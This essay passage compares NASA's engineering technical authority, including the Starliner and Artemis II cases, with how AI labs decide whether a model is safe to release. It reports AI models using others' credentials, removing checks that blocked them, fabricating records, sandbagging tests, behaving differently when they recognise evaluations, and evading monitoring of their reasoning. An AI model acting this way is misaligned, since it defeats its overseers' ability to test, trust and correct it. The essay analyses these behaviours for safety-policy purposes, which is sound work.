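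Amodei had proposed this kind of access in September so that outsiders could check whether a company follows the safety practices it claims, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Anthropic compared the researchers to the inspectors regulators station permanently in large banks. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, thought the comparison showed how small the effort was. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, noting that large banks get teams of examiners with decades of practice.

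Bank examiners work for an agency that can order a bank to change what it does. If METR's researchers concluded that Anthropic was about to release an unsafe model, they could tell the company and the public, but Anthropic could release it anyway.

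## How well the authority has worked at NASA

A technical authority's power to withhold concurrence, which METR lacks, is worth copying only if it has made a difference at NASA. In 2005, when NASA had little experience with the authority, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tried to predict whether it would make a difference.

### A simulation of the new authority

*Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems* (Dulac, Leveson and colleagues, 2005) treats safety as a problem of control. A thermostat keeps a room warm by measuring the temperature and adjusting the heating, and it fails if the reading is wrong or the heater does not respond. Likewise, an organisation stays safe only while the people in charge hear of dangers in time and can act on them. Nancy Leveson, an MIT professor of aeronautics, had set out this approach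 the year before.

The team started with a simple model of how the shuttle programme had drifted towards the loss of Columbia. In the model, meeting the launch schedule raised expectations and added to the pressure to launch more often. Budget cuts and complacency reduced the effort that went into safety. Accidents usually took years to follow, so the cuts seemed harmless and managers made more. Risk rose and fell in long cycles, and each rise was gradual and went unnoticed. The team concluded that managers should examine safety most carefully when a programme looks most successful.

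The team tested changes to NASA in a larger model, built from interviews, accident reports and Leveson's long acquaintance with the agency. In the model, contracting out more work hardly changed risk until NASA could no longer check how the pieces fitted together or oversee their safety, and then risk rose steeply. Adding an independent technical authority reduced risk considerably, but the team had represented the authority as better reporting, better safety reviews and more power for safety officials, so it had assumed most of what it needed to show.

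NASA then asked the team to help plan an assessment of the real authority. The researchers named four ways in which it could fail:

1. It approves something unsafe.
2. It forbids something safe, which holds up NASA's work and costs the authority support.
3. It takes so long to decide that the decision makes little difference.
4. It decides well, but its decisions have too little effect on how NASA builds and flies spacecraft.

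The assessment was based on 200 runs of a model with nine connected parts, including the launch rate, the money for safety, the skills of safety staff, the investigation of incidents and the authority itself. Each run randomly varied the settings that described the authority by up to 30% in either direction. In more than three-quarters of the runs, the authority quickly gains credibility, loses some of it as success makes people complacent, and then settles at a level that keeps risk low for decades. In the other runs, its credibility rises and then collapses because it has too little money, staff or support. After accidents follow, NASA spends more on safety, but the officials have lost too much standing to do much with the money. Overwhelmed safety staff issue large numbers of waivers so that flights can continue.

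The three-quarters figure depends on the values the team started from, so it is not an estimate of the authority's chance of success at NASA. A team that assumed thinner staffing might have seen more collapses. The more useful result is that the same organisation chart led to both success and collapse, and that modest differences in resources and support were enough to change the outcome.

The team also looked for warning signs of a collapse. A growing number of waivers was a poor warning because it became noticeable only once risk was already rising fast. The number of problems under investigation was an earlier sign. Suppose investigators can properly close 10 problems a month and 12 arrive. After a year they are 24 behind. If they then hurry, they miss causes, and some problems recur and lengthen the queue.

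One of the most promising indicators of how well the authority worked was whether it could keep attracting the best engineers, because people inside an organisation know which posts have influence. NASA could track this through staff turnover and job applications.

The design's main weakness was that many of the people who supplied technical authorities with information also worked for the projects. NASA did not correct this when it reorganised.

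### The risk NASA accepted on Starliner

Starliner is a capsule that Boeing built to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. In 2014 NASA awarded Boeing $4.2 billion and SpaceX $2.6 billion to develop separate spacecraft, so that it would have a backup if one could not fly. SpaceX's Crew Dragon first carried people in 2020. Starliner first carried people in June 2024, on a test flight that went badly enough that NASA brought the capsule home without its crew. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026), NASA appointed an independent team to investigate in February 2025 and released its 311-page report on 19 February 2026.

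The trouble was mainly in the small thrusters that steer the capsule. Tests before the first uncrewed flight, in 2019, had shown that they might get hotter than they had been designed and tested for. Thrusters failed on that flight and on the second uncrewed flight, in 2022. NASA still accepted the risk of thruster problems on the crewed flight without resolving the heating, according to *We failed them* in The Space Review. The investigators concluded that in doing so NASA had mischaracterised how serious the danger was. Jared Isaacman, NASA's Administrator since December 2025, told reporters that the inquiries after the uncrewed flights had often settled for a fix or accepted a fault as unexplained, Aerospace America reported.

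If NASA followed its rules on concurrence, the responsible technical authorities agreed to fly Starliner with thrusters that had already had problems on two flights. The MIT team had listed the danger that the authority would itself approve something unsafe. An authority that is independent of a programme's budget can still make this mistake if it lacks information, and much was missing on Starliner. The investigators identified NASA's hands-off approach to the contract as a root cause, because it left the agency knowing too little about the capsule to certify it with confidence. In the MIT model, too, contracting out became dangerous once NASA could no longer oversee the work.

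The investigators named two other root causes. Boeing had not adequately engineered the capsule as a whole system, and the programme had accepted more risk because it wanted two companies able to fly astronauts. Isaacman said witnesses routinely described a belief that the programme's managers could succeed only if Starliner launched.

The launch date added to the pressure. It slipped a little at a time, so the programme spent 41 of the 60 months before the crewed flight within six months of a planned launch. Anyone who proposed a long test or a redesign during those months was proposing to miss a launch that looked close. Paying a technical authority from outside the programme does not remove this pressure, because the authority still works to the programme's schedule.

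### The argument over bringing the crew home

Starliner launched on 5 June 2024 with Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams aboard, for a flight of eight to 14 days. As it approached the station, five thrusters failed. The capsule could no longer move forward and had only weak control over which way it pointed. Four of the thrusters started working again, and it docked. The investigators thought that turning back would have put the crew in more danger than docking. NASA and Boeing then disagreed for much of the summer about whether the two astronauts should return in the capsule.

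Leaders of the commercial crew programme and of Boeing's team held that the risk was acceptable and Starliner was ready to leave. *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (Roberto, 2026) quotes the investigators as writing that technical authorities and staff from the space station programme and flight operations felt that managers undervalued or ignored their input. It took "governance intervention" to ensure that engineers analysed more data before NASA decided. Some interviewees thought that the programme's most forceful people were lobbying for a result. One recalled colleagues asking why they should bother, since the man in charge had already made up his mind.

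Some also felt that NASA's side had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. Thiokol's engineers had faced the same reversal the night before the Challenger launch. On paper, a rule that requires technical authorities to concur puts the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed. But managers in the Starliner meetings could shift that burden to the people with doubts, without breaking the rule, by speaking as though the answer were settled.

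NASA had a formal dissent procedure throughout. Yet one official told the investigators that "there wasn't a clear path for conflict resolution between the teams", Roulette reported for Reuters. The procedure takes disagreements up NASA's own hierarchy and has no obvious next level at Boeing. Ordinary bad management made things worse. The mission team published no agendas for its meetings, so people attended every one in case it decided the crew's return. Engineers complained that they had too little time to study the data. Some suspected that colleagues were choosing which data to share, and saw questions rejected as "out of scope", according to Compliance Podcast Network's *The Starliner, Culture and Compliance*.

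NASA also did not declare a mishap or a "high visibility close call" while the capsule was in orbit. According to *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*, such a declaration would have moved responsibility for the investigation to NASA's safety office. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which advises NASA and Congress, criticised the omission. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on the panel, said that without a declaration it was unclear for too long who owned the risk or who had the authority to decide. NASA has since classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, citing the loss of control and a cost that Isaacman put at about $200 million.

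The investigation's findings should be read with some caution. The team held 66 interviews with people who already knew how the flight had turned out. Some technical authorities said they felt ignored, but that is weaker evidence than a list of objections that managers had failed to answer. Isaacman was also criticising decisions made under an earlier Administrator, Bill Nelson, which was easier than criticising his own. But the interviewees ranged from senior managers to working engineers, and several brought up the conduct of the meetings without being asked.

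### An empty landing

After ground tests of the thrusters in New Mexico, NASA decided to send Starliner home empty, and it landed in September 2024. During the descent, a thruster in the crew module also failed, leaving only one to control the same axis of movement. The investigators wrote that a crew would have died if that one had failed too. Wilmore and Williams returned on a Crew Dragon in March 2025.

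In this case, people who doubted a spacecraft prevailed over managers who were ready to use it, which is the best evidence that NASA's checks can work. How much credit the technical authorities deserve is uncertain. "Governance intervention" might mean a formal refusal to concur or a telephone call from someone senior. The doubters also included the station programme and flight operations, which are not technical authorities. All of the doubters were outside the commercial crew programme, and that may have mattered more than anyone's formal powers.

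NASA also had another spacecraft that could bring the crew back. Some interviewees suspected that leaders who had worked on the shuttle saw accepting the risk as the only real way to get the crew home, because shuttle crews had often had no other. In 2024 caution kept the astronauts in space for months longer and embarrassed Boeing, but it did not strand anyone permanently. An objection is easier to accept when it has consequences like these than when refusing to fly means giving up the mission.

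The flight's result does not show who was right, and neither did Discovery's safe return in 2006. Starliner landed intact, so a crew would probably have survived. The failure during the descent is evidence of danger, but the main argument had been about thrusters in the service module, a different part of the spacecraft. The failure is a stronger reason to distrust the capsule in general than to accept the engineers' particular objections.

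### The heat shield on Artemis II

NASA released the Starliner report, which described how the agency had discouraged dissent, three weeks before managers finished the flight readiness review for Artemis II. The people who approved that flight could therefore read it first. The most contested issue they faced was the heat shield, because a similar one had been damaged in 2022.

NASA said it had found the cause. *NASA's lunar rocket is surrounded by safety concerns*, a news digest for investors from AllMind AI, reports that NASA altered the capsule's path for a gentler re-entry and made no major change to the shield's material. It also mentions experts who feared that schedule and cost had come before an engineering fix. Only one Orion capsule had returned from the Moon before, on a different path, so NASA was relying on its understanding of the cause to predict how the shield would behave.

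NASA's review followed the required steps and ended in agreement, but outside critics such as Charles Camarda had no right to an answer. It is unclear why the managers all agreed. The analysis may have convinced them, or the people most likely to object may have left the agency, as Camarda had. In 2006 NASA published its officials' signed objections, but according to the digest, it blacked out most of its report on the heat shield before Artemis II. It may have had good reasons, such as protecting a contractor's designs, but outside specialists could see only that the managers agreed and could not check the explanation on which the decision rested.

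### One official with two posts

On 22 May 2026, the month after Artemis II flew, Isaacman reorganised NASA. Amit Kshatriya, the associate administrator, also became chief engineer. The centre directors continued to report to him, while the mission directorates, which run the programmes, began to report directly to the Administrator. NASA (2026) said the dual role would ensure "continuity and autonomy in critical engineering decisions". New Space Economy's *NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman Workforce Message Signals a Mission Centered Agency Realignment* (2026) called the changes substantial for an agency that had long balanced technical authority against other interests.

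Engineering probably gained from this. The chief engineer used to receive his authority from the associate administrator. He now holds that post himself and is NASA's most senior civil servant, so an objection that reaches him is one step from the top. He oversees the centres, where most of NASA's engineers work. The mission directorates no longer report to the Administrator through the associate administrator, which separates him somewhat from the managers who answer for schedules. Isaacman had complained in February that senior leaders stayed out of the Starliner dispute, and a chief engineer of this rank could hardly avoid a similar one. Scott Pace, a former NASA official who directs the Space Policy Institute at George Washington University, told SpacePolicyOnline that the reorganisation as a whole "looks reasonable" (*NASA Announces Major Reorganization*, 2026).

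The case against it is that the associate administrator may still decide whether programmes can enter their next phase, since the announcement mentions no change to that duty. If so, one person both approves a programme's progress and is its most senior engineering judge below the Administrator. When NASA promoted Kshatriya to associate administrator under the previous leadership, it said the move put the return to the Moon "at the very core of our agency". The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted an engineering authority with no responsibility for cost or schedule. It is hard to describe the associate administrator that way, as the top civil servant of an agency trying to reach the Moon before China.

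None of this suggests that Kshatriya would dismiss an engineer's concerns. He is a former flight director who knew both Starliner astronauts, and he said publicly that the agency had failed them. When the two posts are separate, a chief engineer who thinks a flight is unwise can write "no go" and leave the associate administrator to argue with it, and other people can later read what each of them thought. But an official who holds both posts settles any conflict between them in private, and an engineer who fails to persuade him has only the Administrator left to try.

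That loss is more certain than the gain, because the higher rank helps engineering only while its holder puts engineering first, and a later Administrator could appoint someone with other priorities without changing a rule. NASA announced no change to its chief of safety or its chief health and medical officer, so those separate checks remain. But only three months earlier, the safety panel had stressed the importance of keeping technical authority strong and independent, according to Military Aerospace's *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026).

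The reorganisation also changed who holds technical authority at Kennedy Space Center, from which NASA launches its crews. Headquarters delegates this authority to centre directors, and Isaacman made Brian Hughes the director of Kennedy. Hughes ran President Trump's campaign in Florida and has no aerospace background, according to SpacePolicyOnline. Engineers below him also hold delegated authority, but some of them now receive it through a director who cannot judge the engineering himself.

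### What a few flights can prove

NASA has not lost a crew since Columbia, but that is only weak evidence that the reforms that followed worked. The shuttle lost two crews in 113 flights, up to and including Columbia's last, and then flew 22 more times before it retired. If the risk had stayed at 2 in 113 per flight, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would have been (1 − 2/113)²², or about two in three. The safe flights were therefore likely even if technical authority had achieved nothing. NASA also worked on the fuel tank's foam during those years, so even a much longer run of safe flights would not show which change was responsible.

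The safe return of Artemis II is very weak evidence that the risk to its crew was low. Suppose that before launch an engineer had thought the chance of losing the crew was equally likely to be 1 in 125, NASA's figure for the capsule before the 2022 flight, or 1 in 10. The crew would probably have come home in either case, so their return should raise her probability that the lower figure is right only from 50% to 52%, or 0.992 ÷ (0.992 + 0.9).

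The effect of NASA's technical authorities is hard to isolate because nobody can observe the same years without them. On Starliner, the station programme and flight operations might have forced the extra analysis by themselves, or they might have given up without support from engineering and safety. The publicly known cases are also unrepresentative. When a technical authority refuses a waiver and a project strengthens a tank, no accident follows and nobody writes about it, while a failure like Starliner leads to a report of more than 300 pages. The authority may therefore have prevented harm many times without any public record.

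Smaller decisions would make better evidence than flights because there are many more of them. NASA's centres are supposed to keep lists of formal dissents. Yearly counts of dissents and refused waivers, and of how many changed a design or a date, would show whether the authority has any effect. They could reveal that it never objects or is always overruled, though they would not show whether its objections were right.

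The MIT team's warning signs can be seen even sooner, and the one about staff does not look good. The safety panel found that people left NASA in 2025 "at a rate not seen in years", and the agency expected to end 2026 with about 15,000 employees, its smallest workforce since 1960, according to SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*. These figures do not show how many of those who left held technical authority, or whether the best engineers who stayed still want to hold it.

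## Whether tests can show that a model is unsafe to release

NASA's technical authorities argue over hardware that engineers can take apart. After each shuttle flight, ships recovered the booster rockets from the sea, and engineers could measure how far hot gas had eroded the O-rings. Such erosion is a failure signature, a measurable physical sign that a part is failing. Engineers could also count the dents that foam made in the shuttle's tiles. After the loss of Columbia, when some at NASA still doubted that foam could break a wing, investigators fired a 1.67-pound (760 g) block of it at a wing panel and made a hole about 16 inches (40 cm) across.

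AI developers have no equivalent inspection, because nobody can find a faulty weight in a model the way an engineer can find a worn part. Each new model is also a new design, so what engineers learn from one may not apply to the next.

Even with a good failure signature, people can disagree about whether a system is safe. In his appendix to the Challenger commission's report, Richard Feynman described how gas had eroded an O-ring by a third of its radius. Experiments had shown that a ring failed only when the cut was a full radius deep, so NASA claimed a safety factor of three, and managers took the engineers' measurement as reassurance. Feynman objected that the design allowed for no erosion, so any erosion meant that something was wrong.

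### What an objector could point to

A record of what its models have already done wrong is the closest thing a developer has to NASA's eroded O-rings. In *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, OpenAI explained how it would track, investigate and disclose such cases, and added six reports from the previous six months. The company also gives AI agents large amounts of computing power to search its models for faults. These agents have found models using other people's credentials to finish a task, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). People who disagree about the future of AI can still use such a record to agree on what the model did.

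In July 2026 OpenAI said it had paused internal deployment of a new model that worked for long periods without supervision, after the model misbehaved. Staff built tests from the failures they had seen and found that improvements on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use. This is encouraging evidence that tests can predict how a model will behave in use, although it comes from the developer and covers only failures that people had already noticed.

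Researchers can also look for signs inside a model. Anthropic uses tools that partly translate a model's internal activity into words, and a second model then judges whether a particular state influenced what the first one did. One such state is treating the situation as a test. For Claude Mythos 5.2, the judge connected that state to a concrete choice in 43% of the records from an automated audit, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. The figure comes from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), a LessWrong forum post in which cheema complained that Anthropic had given little or no estimate of how the recognition changed the model's behaviour. This is like knowing that the erosion was getting deeper, but not whether it weakened the seal.

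### What crossing a threshold proves

A safety authority has a stronger case when it can point to a capability threshold, because the company has already written down that a model at that level needs certain safeguards. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks covers, among other things, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level. According to the Reuters article *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, the company paused internal work on the model where that work did not meet stricter controls. Three and a half weeks later, OpenAI judged that Astra had reached Critical.

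The August wording determines how the company should treat inconclusive tests. The company can carry on while tests are inconclusive if a rule applies only once they have demonstrated a danger, but it has a reason to hold back if the rule applies whenever it cannot rule the danger out. OpenAI's staff did not have to demonstrate a successful attack on a well-defended system before the stricter controls applied.

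But crossing a threshold does not by itself prevent a release. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and its companion model Sol. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's judgement that both models met the Critical threshold for cyberattacks and the High threshold for biological and chemical weapons. Astra was also the first model OpenAI had released that met the High threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI wrote that it had applied its strongest safeguards yet. A safety official who opposed the release would have had to show that those safeguards were inadequate, and the thresholds do not specify what counts as adequate.

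Anthropic has two capability levels for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one concerns a model that significantly helps people with basic technical training make known kinds of weapons. The higher one concerns novel weapons, which could do far more damage than any past catastrophe. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", meaning that they could do significantly more with the model than without it. Anthropic still judged that the model had not reached the higher level.

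Both statements can be true, since a model can save an expert team months of work without helping it invent anything. But the boundary is a matter of judgement. An official at Anthropic who thought the model had crossed it could only have set their opinion against their colleagues' opinions, because there was no measurement that either side would have had to accept.

Test scores may also understate what a model can do. Anthropic warned in its 2026 Risk Report that a model could "sandbag", or deliberately underperform, on tests of dangerous abilities. The company thinks a model might do this on its own initiative or because a person told it to, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. thezvi had the same worry about GPT-6.2, whose scores on some biology tests fell slightly even though OpenAI presented it as a more capable model.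 The drop may have an innocent cause, but a safety official could not tell from the score.

### What 300 clean tests allow

Suppose a safety authority runs *n* independent tests of a model, and the model passes them all. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce such a run only 5% of the time:

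(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, a million uses by customers could produce up to 10,000 failures. To bring the limit down to one failure in a million uses, the authority would need 3 million clean runs. The runs would also have to differ substantially from one another, because 300 versions of the same request are closer to one test than to 300.

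A limit of 1% may be good enough when a failure means a badly formatted spreadsheet, but it is far too high when a failure means a catastrophe. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues suggest 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance that a group of AI systems causes a catastrophe during the whole period a company is permitted to run them. If customers use the systems 100 million times in that period, the chance per use has to be below 1 in 100 billion. Proving this by testing alone would take about 300 billion runs without a catastrophe.

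Refusing a release takes much less evidence than approving one. Investigators needed only one shot with a block of foam to show that foam could break the shuttle's wing, and one clear failure shows that a model can fail. Tests are therefore better at supporting an objection than at answering one. An official who has found no failures cannot show that the model is dangerous or assure anyone that it is safe.

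### Models that recognise a test

The 3/*n* rule assumes that a model behaves in tests as it does in use. This is increasingly doubtful, because models can notice signs that a situation is artificial, such as inconsistent replies from a simulated tool or an obstacle that looks designed to provoke a certain response. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, though the term need not imply anything about consciousness. The signs matter for a test only if they change what the model does.

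In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They collected 746 records of conversations and longer tasks from both settings and asked each model which were tests. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors. Because the researchers asked directly, they treat the results as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. They also had to assume that the models answered honestly.

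Models seem to recognize tests less often without prompting, but Anthropic's researchers found internal signs of such recognition in about 26% of problems from a well-known programming test and 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding, compared with under 1% of real conversations. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites these figures in arguing that developers draw conclusions their tests cannot support.

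They prove that an average score cannot show whether a model behaves differently in tests and in use. One model might misbehave in every test-like setting and never elsewhere, while another misbehaves half the time everywhere. On an equal mix of the two kinds of setting, both misbehave half the time, and a larger sample only makes that figure more precise. In another example, a company wants a model to scheme, or secretly pursue its own aims, in no more than 10% of real uses. The model schemes in 5% of tests, so the company releases it. If recognising the tests lowered the rate by 20 percentage points, the rate in real use is 25%, which exceeds the company's limit.

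The 300 clean runs also provide less evidence if the model recognises some of them as tests. If it recognises 80% of them and always behaves well in those, only the other 60 are evidence about ordinary use. The upper limit on the failure rate then rises from 1% to 3/60, or 5%, which allows 50,000 failures in a million uses. If the model recognises every test, the clean runs set no limit on the failure rate.

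A safety authority could allow for this if recognition always made models behave better. Some results point that way. In *SayDo* (2026), a set of safety tests for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous tasks when its written reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% when its reasoning did not. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying the task measured agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice called it very tentative.

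OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found the opposite in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They compared six models in a test of whether a model respects warnings it comes across with the same models in similar real work, taken from anonymised programming sessions. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae. In their reasoning, the models mentioned being in a test in 57% to 84% of the test cases, but also in 5% to 24% of the real ones.

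Hsu and Arnesen then told a model only that it was being tested, which did not significantly change its results. Its results improved substantially when it was correctly told what the test was for, and worsened substantially when the description was wrong. When the model worked out the aim for itself, 61.3% of attempts succeeded, compared with 22.8% when it mistook the warning for a test of whether it could resist malicious instructions planted in its material. Ignoring the warning would make some sense if that were the aim. The tests were only approximately matched to real sessions, and six models are a small sample, but the result explains how recognizing a test can either improve or worsen a model's results. In one *SayDo* task, a model noted in its reasoning that the right response might be to refuse, guessed that "the eval probably wants the pour done", and had the robot pour the liquid.

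Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a more extreme case, which Anthropic created on purpose. Researchers trained a version of Claude Opus on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which taught it to cheat. It still refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot, but it stopped refusing when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible. A test with these cues would have made the model seem more dangerous than most users would find it.

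No standard correction will work, then, because recognizing a test can make one model's results too good and another's too bad. But as Vishwarupe and colleagues point out, a model that does something in a test can do it, even if it recognized the test. If it breaks into a well-defended computer during an evaluation, for example, it has the skill to do so. Recognition instead removes the support for claims about how often a model misbehaves in use, or that it never will. It therefore weakens the case for releasing a model more than the case that the model has a dangerous ability.

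*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic document about an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated. A technical authority at NASA who had lost confidence in the test data could likewise withhold concurrence.

Developers are trying to make their tests more realistic. Anthropic builds some of its tests from real internal records. In *How we measure alignment* (2026), OpenAI described using fixed tests together with monitoring during training and use, and audits that search for faults. But it also acknowledged that a setting realistic enough for one generation of models may look artificial to the next, so existing tests may not be good enough for later models.

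### A trial with 153 novices

Another kind of test measures what people can do with a model's help. For biological weapons, it measures whether a model helps people without training do laboratory work they otherwise couldn't. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of this with 153 novices in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. Some had help from AI models, and the others had only the internet. The tasks stood in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic material.

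Similar shares of the two groups completed the core sequence of tasks: 5.2% of those with AI help (about four people) and 6.6% of those without (about five). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. When the tasks were pooled, AI multiplied a novice's chance of success on a typical task by an estimated 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. This means the models might have made novices a quarter less likely to succeed, or more than doubled their chances.

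The trial was too small to detect even a large effect on the full sequence. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10% would need roughly 430 people in each group, and this one had fewer than 80. The models were also more than a year old by late 2026. An executive who wanted to release a new model could fairly cite the trial as the best direct evidence available, and a safety official could fairly reply that it does not rule out a doubling of the danger. With this evidence, the release would go ahead only if the official had to prove that the model was unsafe.

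### The dispute over catastrophic risk

When results are this ambiguous, people rely on what they already believed about the hazard. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, calls warnings of human extinction "doomsday narratives", and the investor David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI, said the warnings were "becoming a panic", CBS News reported. Huang and Sacks have business reasons to want fewer restrictions, but the case for scepticism does not depend on them.

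A biological attack would require someone who wants to kill thousands of people, gets past a model's safeguards, obtains the materials, succeeds in the laboratory and avoids arrest. If each of these five steps had an independent 1-in-10 chance, all five would succeed once in 100,000 attempts. The novice trial also suggests that high scores on written biology tests do not easily translate into practical skill. An official who can refuse a release because of a harm nobody has seen has no clear point at which to approve one, since there will always be some danger that nobody has tested for. Each refusal also withholds a useful model from people it would have helped.

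Those who fear a catastrophe can answer that the five steps are not independent, because a model that is good at planning, biology and deception could help with all of them. Doubling the chance of success at each step would make the whole sequence 32 times as likely. Loss of control does not require a malicious person, and the attack on Hugging Face began inside one of OpenAI's own tests. The harmless record of earlier models is weak evidence that later ones will be safe, because the danger is supposed to come from abilities that the earlier models lacked. Companies usually learn from their accidents, but they may not get the chance after a severe enough one.

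Some of the people closest to the newest models are worried. Jacob Coxon, who has worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, warned in September that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". In November, Business Standard relayed an Axios report that employees at the two companies doubted whether some unreleased models could be released safely. Axios's sources said some of those models had shown signs of concealing their reasoning. The sources were unnamed, and anxious employees may be more likely than calm ones to talk to reporters. But unlike most sceptics, these employees have seen the models at work.

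A trial several times larger, using current models, could narrow the disagreement about biological weapons by giving either sceptics or pessimists a reason to reconsider. The two sides do not agree on which test result would count as evidence about loss of control. A safety authority can avoid part of this dispute by relying on faults that both sides recognise, as OpenAI did when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra for exceeding what users had authorised. But it could not use that approach to refuse a model that behaved well in every test and was dangerous only if the pessimists were right.

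### How different NASA really was

NASA's engineers and managers also disagreed. The engineers estimated the risk of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, and the managers at 1 in 100,000. The flight record before Challenger didn't show which estimate was right, because 24 safe flights were compatible, by the 3/*n* rule, with any loss rate up to about 12%. The loss of Challenger on the 25th flight discredited the managers' figure, since the chance of losing at least one shuttle in 25 flights was about 0.025% at their rate and about 22% at the engineers' rate.

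A thousandfold disagreement about risk is therefore not unique to AI. But NASA's engineers and managers were estimating the risk of the same event, and they could compare the shuttle with other rockets. Feynman cited a safety officer who had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 rocket flights, or about 1 in 24. Based on this, he thought special care might bring the failure rate for a mature rocket below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Anyone could check the count and argue about the adjustment. A safety authority at an AI company has no such record of comparable releases, and some of the people it must persuade think the event it fears cannot happen.

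### Putting the burden on whoever wants to proceed

At the teleconference before Challenger's launch, the burden of proof fell on the engineers who wanted to wait. A safety case, the written argument that Google DeepMind requires before some releases, puts that burden on the people who want to go ahead. Six British industries use safety cases, according to Clymer and colleagues.

In their version for AI, a developer describes the system and where it will operate, lists the outcomes that would be unacceptable, and argues that each of them is sufficiently unlikely. It can draw on four kinds of argument:

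- **Inability:** the model could not cause the outcome even without safeguards. Testers support this by training it on related tasks and showing that it still fails.
- **Control:** the model might be able to cause the outcome, but monitoring and restrictions would stop it. Testers assume that some users or copies of the model will try their best to get round them.
- **Trustworthiness:** the model could do it, but reliably behaves as its developer intends.
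- **Deference:** AI advisers that have earned people's trust judge the model to be safe.

For cyberattacks, OpenAI gave up the first argument when it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. A safety case for Astra would then have had to rely mainly on control, which is more robust than trustworthiness when models recognise tests because it does not depend on good behaviour during the evaluation.

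A safety case also makes an objector's job easier. A safety official can look for the weakest step in the argument and ask the developer to repair it, without having to prove that the model is dangerous. METR did something like this in May 2026, when it found that Anthropic's claim about the risk from automated research was inadequately supported. It did not have to show that the risk was high. To stop developers from choosing only the evidence that suits them, Clymer and colleagues recommend that reviewers also consider a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous.

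The main objection is that nobody yet knows how to write a convincing safety case for a very capable model. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues largely conceded this. They rated 16 example arguments for how practical they were, how much confidence they could provide and whether they would still work for very powerful systems, and none got full marks on all three. They expected the main arguments for trustworthiness to need fundamental research advances. Some of the difficulties have grown since then. Arguments that a model is unable to cause serious harm fail as models become more capable, and models' ability to recognise tests undermines evidence that they are trustworthy. Control often depends on monitoring a model's written reasoning, but thezvi noted that OpenAI had reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading such monitoring in some tests.

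If a company required a convincing safety case anyway, it might have to stop releasing its most capable models. People who fear a catastrophe may think that is the right result. More likely, reviewers would lower their standards until the cases passed, and the company would make much the same decisions with more documentation. Reviewers would be especially likely to do this if they worked for the developer, as they do at Google DeepMind.

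A developer can make the task easier by claiming less. Suppose it wants to let a few customers use a model 2,000 times under supervision, with no access to anything it could permanently damage. If its 300 clean tests resemble that use, they support a claim that the model will fail no more than about 20 times, which is few enough for staff to examine every failure. Developers can make this kind of argument today for faults that people can notice and correct. The argument doesn't work for a model that might enable an attack on the scale Anthropic's higher level describes, because even one failure would be unacceptable.

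## Whether release is the right moment to control

NASA decides whether to launch at a natural dividing line. Until the solid boosters light, a rocket mainly endangers the people working near it, and afterwards nobody can switch the boosters off. Release is a much less clear dividing line for an AI model. The model can do damage during training or testing, before anyone proposes to release it, and even a convincing safety case for release cannot prevent that. If the developer keeps the weights on computers it controls, it can also withdraw the model long after customers start using it. A company that concentrates its scrutiny on release day may therefore miss dangers that arise before or after it.

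### The attack on Hugging Face

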